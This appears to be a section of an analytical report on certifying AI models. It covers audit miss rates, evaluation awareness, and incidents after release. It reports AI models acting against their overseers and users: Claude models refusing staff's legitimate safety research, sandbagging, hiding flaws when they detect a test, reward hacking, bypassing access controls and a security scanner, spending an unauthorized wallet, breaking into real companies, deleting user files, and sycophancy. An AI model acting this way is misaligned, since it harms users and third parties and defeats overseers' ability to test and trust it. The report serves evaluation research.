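Suppose that 5 percent of models like the one under review have a certain flaw, that an audit misses it half the time, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have the flaw. The audit catches 25 of them and passes the other 25 along with all 950 sound models. The probability that a model with a clean audit has the flaw is therefore 25/975, or about 2.6 percent. In general, if the prior probability of a flaw is p and the miss rate is m, Bayes' rule gives

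P(flaw | clean audit) = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

The next table applies this formula to success rates from the games, again with a prior of 5 percent and no false alarms.

| Audit | Miss rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated investigator in Anthropic's game, single run | 87% | 4.4% |
| Automated investigator in Anthropic's game, combined runs | 58% | 3.0% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 64.5% | 3.3% |
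| AuditBench, best tool | 42% | 2.2% |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average over all tools | 77.8% | 3.9% |

A clean result from even the best of these audits only roughly halves the probability of a flaw. The prior probability of a flaw matters at least as much as the audit, and nobody has measured it for the flaws that worry developers most. If the prior is 50 percent and the audit misses half of all flaws, the probability after a clean audit is still 33 percent.

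The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. Every AuditBench model has a flaw and the agent gets ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would accuse a sound model. If the audit in the first example wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound models, only 665 of the 950 would pass, and the probability of a flaw after a clean result would rise to 3.6 percent. An audit that flags sound and flawed models equally often provides no information. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the only model the blue team cleared was a sandbagger.

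A second audit with the same miss rate would reduce the probability from 2.6 percent to 1.3 percent, but only if its misses were independent of the first one's. Combining runs of the automated investigator helped because a single run could fail by pursuing the wrong idea. If an audit misses a flaw because none of its methods can reveal it, a repeat of the audit on the same frozen weights will miss it again, and the probability stays at 2.6 percent. Reducing it further requires a different method, a better auditor or evidence from actual use.

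### Whether planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones

These miss rates apply to flaws that researchers planted, usually by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. This can make a flaw unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 such models with their originals. It runs each pair on random web text and averages the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it writes makes it produce text that resembles its training data, even when the prompt is unrelated. A model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models,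 and specific details over 30 times as well.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces, which suggests they come from training repeatedly on one subject. But subtler traces can survive this. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token, and identify the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. The method still worked when there was twice as much ordinary text as planted material. On a model with dozens of hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them.

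Both methods need a version of the model from before it acquired the flaw. A natural flaw may develop gradually throughout training, leaving no such version. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case. When they planted a behavior after training their introspection weights, the model described it in 22 to 26 percent of answers. When the model already had the behavior before they trained those weights, the rate fell to between 8 and 10 percent. That is still better than the zero percent they got by direct questioning, but the drop suggests that success on freshly planted flaws overstates how well the method would find old ones.

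Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because red teams work to hide them. Before being trained not to confess, AuditBench models that had learned their behavior from documents revealed it in about 51 percent of answers to test prompts. After the stricter version of that training, the figure fell to about 2 percent. A model that acquired a flaw by accident might reveal it freely. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging. They trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without any reasoning, whereas a model that chose for itself when to underperform might have to reason about it in writing, where auditors could read it. In a practice game with cruder sandbaggers, the blue team caught one of two, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

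Some of these differences make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones and others make them harder, and nobody has measured the size of either effect. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors and differed only in their training. The success rate for a natural flaw could fall inside or outside this range. Auditors would probably find a habit that shows in everyday answers more easily than most AuditBench behaviors, but a tendency that is spread thinly through the weights and has a rare trigger is likely to be harder to find than any of them.

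The games also leave out models that recognize an audit and behave well until it is over. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to do this, but one saboteur, under pressure to release another model without authorization, wrote in its reasoning that refusing might earn it trust if the situation was a test, and then refused.

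## Models that recognize when they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It does not undermine a certificate if the model behaves the same way in both. The saboteur that refused an order after reasoning that the situation might be a test is more troubling, because its refusal may be weak evidence of what it would do when nobody was checking.

Suppose CodeBot skips tedious security checks unless something in its input suggests a test. The absence of any such sign triggers the flaw. If every test input contains a sign, then ε, the share of test inputs with the trigger in Srivastava's formula, is zero. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ then equals 1 for any number of tests m, so the worst-case bound on the evaluator's error stays at δL/4 even after ten million tests. When the trigger was merely rare, three million tests reduced the bound nearly to zero.

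A model can distinguish tests from real use, mention a possible test without prompting, or behave differently because it recognizes a test. These three findings are easy to confuse, but only the change in behavior makes test results misleading, and it is the hardest to measure.

### Recognizing a test and mentioning it

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The team tested GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Another AI played the user and made up the results of the model's tool calls. To make the setting convincing, the team intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and imitated its tools and the way it manages a conversation.

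Across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. The Opus 4.5 snapshot did so in 12.7 and 17.1 percent. But when the team showed each model two transcripts and asked which came from a test, the snapshot did as well as Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. A certifier who only counted mentions would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was better at recognizing tests.

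GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not read its private reasoning, and the model writes little while using tools. Mentioning a test also doesn't show that a model believes it is in one. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

The procedure also lowers the count, because the AI playing the user could rewind a conversation and try again when the model became suspicious. Rewinding helps find scenarios the model accepts as real, but it could also select for conversations in which the model's suspicion is harder to see. The team expects this effect to be minor for current models.

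Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, but human reviewers checked a sample of them and judged every conversation in it a false alarm. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

### What developers report

Models don't always say when they suspect a test, so developers also look for signs of recognition in the models' internal activity. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which they did not always put into words. Its newest figures are for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it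 made.

Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A transcript gets the score only if recognition affected some choice, but that choice could be whether to refuse a harmful request or just how to word an answer. The audit is badly biased if the model behaved better in those transcripts than it would in real use, but it may be fine if recognition mostly affected phrasing.

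OpenAI studies a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in its task. Its system cards cover the cases that appear in a model's written reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced more of them than GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay legible in that reasoning as training continues. A falling count could mean that a model metagames less or that it writes less of it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, which makes the second possibility harder to dismiss.

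### Whether recognition changes behavior

One clear case comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of ability rather than safety that measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Answers obtained this way don't measure how well the model searches.

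A simple experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. In one of two versions, the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it, but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. An evaluator who used only the labeled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on the unlabeled one by a factor of almost five.

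This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Few real tests are labeled so plainly, and the model may have taken the line as a hint to follow the rules. But other results suggest the same thing. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. It still cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The apparent improvement in honesty may apply mainly to traps the model can recognize.

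The same doubt applies to a result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Better training could explain the difference, but so could better recognition of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

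Researchers can try to determine whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by finding the internal activity associated with that recognition and weakening it while the model works. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that card, the altered model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Internal evidence suggested that in about 29 percent of audit transcripts, the unaltered model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test.

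The audit therefore probably made Mythos Preview look more resistant to misuse than it was. The result is more reassuring about deception, but only if the suppression worked. If some of the recognition remained, its true effect could be larger than measured. The suppression might also have made the model more compliant by weakening something else, such as general caution. AuditBench found that a tool meant to make models more honest often had an unintended effect, making them confess to faults they didn't have. Weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount would give a useful comparison.

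### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can also remove the signs of a test instead of changing the model. Souly and colleagues took records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, had a language model summarize the task in each session, and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. Because the tasks matched, any difference between the simulated and real sessions had to come from the environment, such as an unnatural user or a fake-looking file.

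The three Claude models could hardly tell these sessions apart. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62 percent of the time. The new environment also improved on Petri, the public testing tool it is built on. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the two, it judged the new environment's scenario less like a test 74 percent of the time.

The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the stakes were unusually high. Realistic files and users can't remove this clue, since it comes from the task itself. The clue wouldn't matter if tests and real use contained the same tasks in the same proportions, because a model would then be equally suspicious in both. But ordinary coding sessions offer few chances to sabotage safety research, so an evaluator who wants to test for sabotage has to invent them.

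One finding did carry over to real work. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot frequently refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when the institute's staff asked for help with their own research. One of those projects involved editing transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use.

Besides simulating replies to old ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from production, and Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests come from real users, so they are harder for a model to identify as a test. But they are a better guide to everyday misuse than to situations the model has not yet faced.

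Even a perfect imitation of real use may fail to expose a model that misbehaves only when it has positive evidence that the situation is real. Such a model treats every situation as a possible test, so removing the signs of a test makes no difference. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) calls this "deployment awareness" and proposes making real use look more like testing, to keep the model unsure. Nobody has rigorously measured deployment awareness. The proposal could also backfire, since models have already broken into real systems that they took for simulations.

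Developers could also limit what models learn about testing. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests filtering details of specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods out of the pretraining data, which developers would have to do before the freeze. Cam acknowledges that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Freezing helps a little, because a frozen model can't have read about a test designed after its training ended. It could still recognize the style of the test, or look it up if it has web access.

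### Different dispositions, the same test record

Different inner dispositions can produce the same test record. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves this for any finite set of tests under certain conditions. In the proof, a model's answer depends on the conversation so far, h, and on a signal, z, that carries some information about whether the situation is a test, such as an explicit statement or just a typical prompt format.

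The theorem has three conditions:

- Evaluators observe the model's behavior in only a finite set of conversations.
- The model is flexible enough for its behavior to depend on z.
- Two dispositions exist that lead to the same behavior in all the tested conversations and to different behavior elsewhere.

The probability of a transcript is the probability of the evaluator's messages times the probability of the model's answers, averaged over the possible values of z. Since the two dispositions give the same answers with the same probabilities throughout testing, every possible test record has the same probability under both. No analysis of the records can therefore distinguish them, however many times the tests are repeated.

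As in Agarwal's argument, the last condition already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem matters in practice only if such pairs of dispositions occur, and Santos-Grueiro gives two examples. The first is a simulation in which agents cross a small grid containing lava. Guardrails are always visible in testing but only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In use, they failed 0.024 and 48.4 percent of the time, respectively.

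The other example is a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described real use. With the original instructions, it chose the right label for every new prompt. With paraphrased instructions, it did so in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The model had learned to respond to particular wording and had no general grasp of what a test is. An evaluator who varied the instructions would have noticed something odd. The experiment shows that a developer can easily train a model to switch behavior, but not that ordinary training has this effect.

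Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and real use. The frequency of any behavior can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's input carries about which of the two it is in. A simpler version applies when tests and real use are equally common. If no one who sees the model's input can guess which is happening with accuracy above q, the frequency of any behavior can differ by at most 2q − 1, because a larger difference would itself allow more accurate guesses.

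If the Opus 4.5 snapshot's 62 percent accuracy were the best possible, a behavior that never appeared in testing could appear in up to 24 percent of real uses. Even an accuracy of 50.5 percent would allow a difference of up to 1 percentage point between testing and real use, or 100,000 cases a day at 10 million daily uses. The actual difference could be zero. But a model's accuracy when asked to guess may understate how much information its input contains, so evaluators can't safely use it as q.

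White-box evidence could help because two dispositions may produce the same answers through different internal computations. A model that first checks for signs of a test might show activity that a consistently safe model does not. Evaluators can go further by suppressing the signal z and observing how the model behaves when z has less influence. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current interpretability tools can guarantee a correct verdict. Evaluators would still have to find the relevant activity and show that it leads to harmful behavior, because a safe model may also recognize tests.

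### Whether checking is harder than preventing

Checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training one that doesn't deceive. The evaluator may face a highly capable model that is trying to avoid detection, which a developer who prevents deception from arising doesn't necessarily face. If regulators require only behavioral tests by outsiders who can't inspect the weights or earlier checkpoints, and passing becomes synonymous with safety, developers will have little incentive to do the additional work of preventing deception.

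Regulators could instead accept evidence about the training procedure, including arguments for why it should not produce a deceptive model. But someone would still have to show that the procedure works. Good test results alone can't show this, since a deceptive model might achieve them too. Proof that the developer followed the procedure wouldn't be enough either. Preventing deception may be easier than detecting it, but certifying that prevention succeeded involves much of the same difficulty as detection.

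Even imperfect tests rule out many bad models. Santos-Grueiro calls behavioral evaluation indispensable for measuring ability and filtering out clearly incompetent systems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and 40 of those show it in tests while the other 10 hide it whenever they detect a test. If testing catches all 40 and raises no false alarms, 960 models pass, and 10 of them are flawed. An approved model then has about a 1 percent chance of having the flaw, compared with 5 percent without testing.

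The benefit shrinks if developers retrain the models that failed. Suppose retraining fixes 30 of the 40 and teaches the other 10 to hide the flaw, as adversarial training sometimes did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. All 1,000 models would then pass, and 20 would be flawed, which doubles the probability to 2 percent. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and withholding detailed results that developers could train against.

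## Flaws found in AI models after release

The experiments with planted flaws show that evaluators can miss a flaw, but not whether they have missed any in models that developers approved. The best evidence on that question comes from the few incidents that companies have described publicly. An incident bears directly on certification only if the developer had approved the model. Testing is meant to reveal misbehavior before release, but it can do so only if someone reads the results.

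### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

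OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed. The company had run standard question sets on ability and behavior, safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The question set results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. No test required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of the staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

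The tests missed the sycophancy because of what they counted as a failure, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The trial already used real conversations, and the sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, and a model that has learned to win approval will naturally do well on a test that measures approval.

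The flaw was in the weights, but OpenAI could limit the harm before replacing them. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Users were exposed to the flaw for about five days. OpenAI could respond quickly because it had kept an earlier checkpoint and controlled the servers. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioral problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

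### OpenAI's agents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had described 19 incidents of misbehaving agents on a public page. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most occurred in May or June and that the company took months to discover or disclose them. In one incident, a government website blocked an internal model's request, so the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The AI grader scoring the task marked some of the answers correct and did not consistently flag the behavior.

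In another incident, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned, and used them to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

These models were internal or under test, so neither incident is itself a certification failure. But GPT-5.6 Sol was in public use by mid-July, so OpenAI approved it without knowing about the wallet. It is uncertain whether the released checkpoint would have done the same, since the model in the test may have been a different member of the family.

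More direct evidence of a flaw comes from the released GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The OECD's AI-generated assessment attributes the deletions to how the model interpreted instructions and permissions. This is weak evidence for deciding whether the cause lay in the weights, in the settings that controlled what the model could delete, or in both.

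OpenAI's tests may have partly detected this kind of behavior. SiliconANGLE reports that when OpenAI's agents made thousands of unwanted edits to a coding wiki, the company regarded the episode as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, partly in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. A developer can detect a tendency in testing, underestimate the harm it will do, and approve the model. In that case, a better test would help only if it estimated the harm more accurately.

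Internal use can serve as another test before release. OpenAI paused its internal deployment of a new model for long tasks after incidents such as one in which the model worked around a security scanner and openly said so. The company then turned the incidents into new evaluations. This case is more encouraging for certification because the developer found the problem while it could still keep the model from the public.

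### Claude's attacks on real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar incidents. Within a day it had found three in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The two organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

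All four happened in exercises that asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | Approved when Anthropic found the incident? | What the model did | What happened when researchers replayed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Hints that the internet was real made little difference; an explicit statement stopped the upload |
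| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and deleted a user's account | A notice forbidding access cut further action from 69 to 23 percent of replays |
| Internal research model | No | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped after recognizing that the company was real | It stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | No, but a later checkpoint was | Tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, then took control of an outsider's machine | No replays |

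Only Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 are directly relevant to certification. Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before release, so it could have used evidence of the flaws in its decisions if anyone had looked for it in time. The search began more than three months after Opus 4.7's release. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

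Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline, but it changed its view after studying Mythos 5 more closely. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the exercise on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. When researchers made the evidence more obvious, the model mentioned more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

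The configuration error made the harm possible, but the disposition to cause it was in the weights. Another incident, reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), supports this reading. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorized actions online. Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify attacks it had described as unacceptable on the real internet, so suspecting a test did not make it behave better.

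Anthropic's audits missed this because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Once the company built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.7. At the 82 percent rate, two independent runs would have had about a 97 percent chance of revealing the problem. Like the older payment library in the CodeBot example, the trigger was easy to test once someone had thought of it. But the rate would probably be lower in a normal exercise, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior. Mythos 5 was also right this time that its surroundings were simulated.

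The audits did find weak evidence of the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out the boundary training a mistake. With both Mythos 5 and GPT-4o, developers gave more weight to clear evidence that people preferred the flawed version than to much weaker evidence of a problem.

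Anthropic has added the missing scenarios to its tests and expanded the boundary training for later models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulated exercises. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The filters on the released Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

### When behavior changes but the weights do not

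In August 2025, Claude users began to complain about worse answers. The cause was three bugs in the infrastructure that served the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One affected some requests to Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ reports that about 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected at the worst hour. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) reports that earlier faults had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

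Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, according to its later account, which Willison quotes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. Since Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, the same weights could give good answers on one server and poor ones on another. An evaluator who tested the certified weights on a server that was working properly would have found nothing wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's status page, records that it fixed the infrastructure and declared the incident closed on September 17.

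The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning in Claude Code was another fault of this kind, and it lasted 15 days. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic's developers had been checking a system that had the right weights but differed from the one users had. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

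### A certificate attached to a name

Most users and outside evaluators reach a commercial model through a name, such as GPT-4o, and cannot see what runs behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examine what this does to a safety finding. They write

r(i; c) = s,

where i is the name, c is the circumstances of a request, such as its time and place, and s is the configuration that answers it. The configuration includes the weights, system prompt, filters, hardware and anything else that might affect the evaluated behavior. The name is stable if it leads to the same configuration in all the circumstances for which someone wants to use the finding.

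A finding is "bound" if the system's name is stable in this sense, so that later users can tell which system the finding describes. Otherwise it is "unbound". An unbound finding may be correct about the system that evaluators tested, but nobody can tell from the name alone whether it applies to the system in use.

For example, GPT-4o kept the same name when OpenAI introduced the sycophantic version and again when it restored the old one, so a researcher who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether the results still held. Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss xAI's Grok, which reportedly could generate sexualized images of minors in December 2025. Regulators in several jurisdictions responded, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one was supposed to fix the problem.

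Some providers offer dated model names that are meant to refer to a fixed version. To test whether they do, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months. They used the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI supplies to help customers notice configuration changes. None of the names, including the dated ones, was stable enough for their purposes.

The fingerprint could change because of a serving software update that had no effect on safety, so a change doesn't mean that OpenAI was secretly replacing the weights. But an outsider can't tell a harmless change from an important one. A certificate issued for "CodeBot" in January could therefore be attached to a different system by July, even if the developer had kept the weights frozen as promised. The developer could avoid some of the confusion by certifying an exact checkpoint and stating which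 prompts, filters and tools the finding depends on.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using secure hardware to prove what a provider is running. They also suggest that outsiders regularly send the model a set of questions and look for changes in its answers, which is easier to introduce than the hardware but less reliable. A provider that knows the questions can tune a new configuration to answer them like the old one. Even without such tuning, the classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained could hardly distinguish a model from its compressed version.

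### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Models that people can download are easier to match to a certificate. The certificate can include a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then confirm that it is the certified checkpoint. The prompts and software around the weights may still vary.

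When GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic, OpenAI could replace it because users reached it through the company's servers. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model and withdraw its certificate, but neither step deletes the copies that people already have.

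The developer also can't impose a temporary fix. It might publish a new filter or system prompt, but each user would have to install it, and anyone with the weights can easily disable it. Casper and colleagues point out that users have already modified thousands of text models to remove their safeguards. Nobody can monitor all the copies, so the developer may not learn how often a flaw causes harm. Open weights do make it easier for independent researchers to find flaws, and a user who learns of one can retrain her own copy, but this doesn't change other people's copies.

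Evaluators therefore have good reason to set a stricter standard for weights that a developer plans to publish, because the same miss rate leads to more lasting harm if the developer cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues discuss precautions including staged release, in which the developer offers limited access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. How much this helps depends on how long the stage lasts and what users do during it. A week would probably have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it might not have revealed the flaw in Opus 4.7, which Anthropic discovered only after the model had been on the market for three months, by searching its own test records.

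### Why disclosed cases give no miss rate

These incidents prove that developers sometimes approve flawed models, but they can't show how often. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many flawed models were evaluated and how many of those passed. Disclosed cases include only flawed models that passed and whose flaws somebody noticed and made public.

Some flaws are much easier to notice than others. Millions of people could recognize flattery in their own conversations with GPT-4o, but customers of a shop that used CodeBot might never learn that the shop's software lacked a refund check. A successful backdoor might leave no sign that the model was involved.

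Whether a flaw becomes public also depends on the company. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits in the wiki incident, and the company knew about them for weeks before Reuters exposed the episode. OpenAI replied that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation or use. In September 2026, it published its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A rise in disclosed incidents after that date could reflect the framework, worse models, or both.

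The same bias affects collections of cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post the other three. Anthropic may have the higher count only because it publishes more, not because its agents behave worse. METR adds that the public descriptions often contain little detail, which makes the incidents hard to grade.

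If people notice and publish a fraction q of all missed flaws, then d disclosed cases imply about d/q flaws in total. Five cases would imply ten flaws if q were 50 percent and 500 if it were 1 percent. Nobody knows q, and it is surely different for problems with a chatbot's tone than for hidden backdoors.

Searching a developer's records avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on complaints. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence about one kind of incident in one company's records, but the search could not have found flaws that don't involve the internet.

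Even a complete search would count harmful runs rather than flawed models. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 4 in 100,000. When Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5, one of the models responsible, took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs. The first rate also covers other models, and it is low largely because few exercises combined an impossible task with an accidental internet connection. Neither rate shows how often Mythos 5 would misbehave for its users, because nobody has measured how often their work creates similar conditions.

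## The record of approved medical AI and medicines

Medicine has better records of flaws in approved products than the AI industry does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the medicines and AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and it records recalls and safety warnings. Researchers can therefore count how many of the products authorized in a given period were later recalled or received a safety warning. Nearly all of these products went on sale in a fixed form.

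### What the FDA means by a locked algorithm

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different reading after an update. A chatbot with frozen weights doesn't strictly meet the definition of locked, because its answers depend partly on chance.

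By 2019 the FDA had typically authorized only locked algorithms. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that, under American device law, a product is evaluated at one point in time and expected to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device's performance, intended use or algorithm usually has to apply again, so an algorithm that kept retraining itself could need repeated reviews. The preference for locked algorithms thus seems to have come from a procedure designed for hardware, not from evidence that they are safer.

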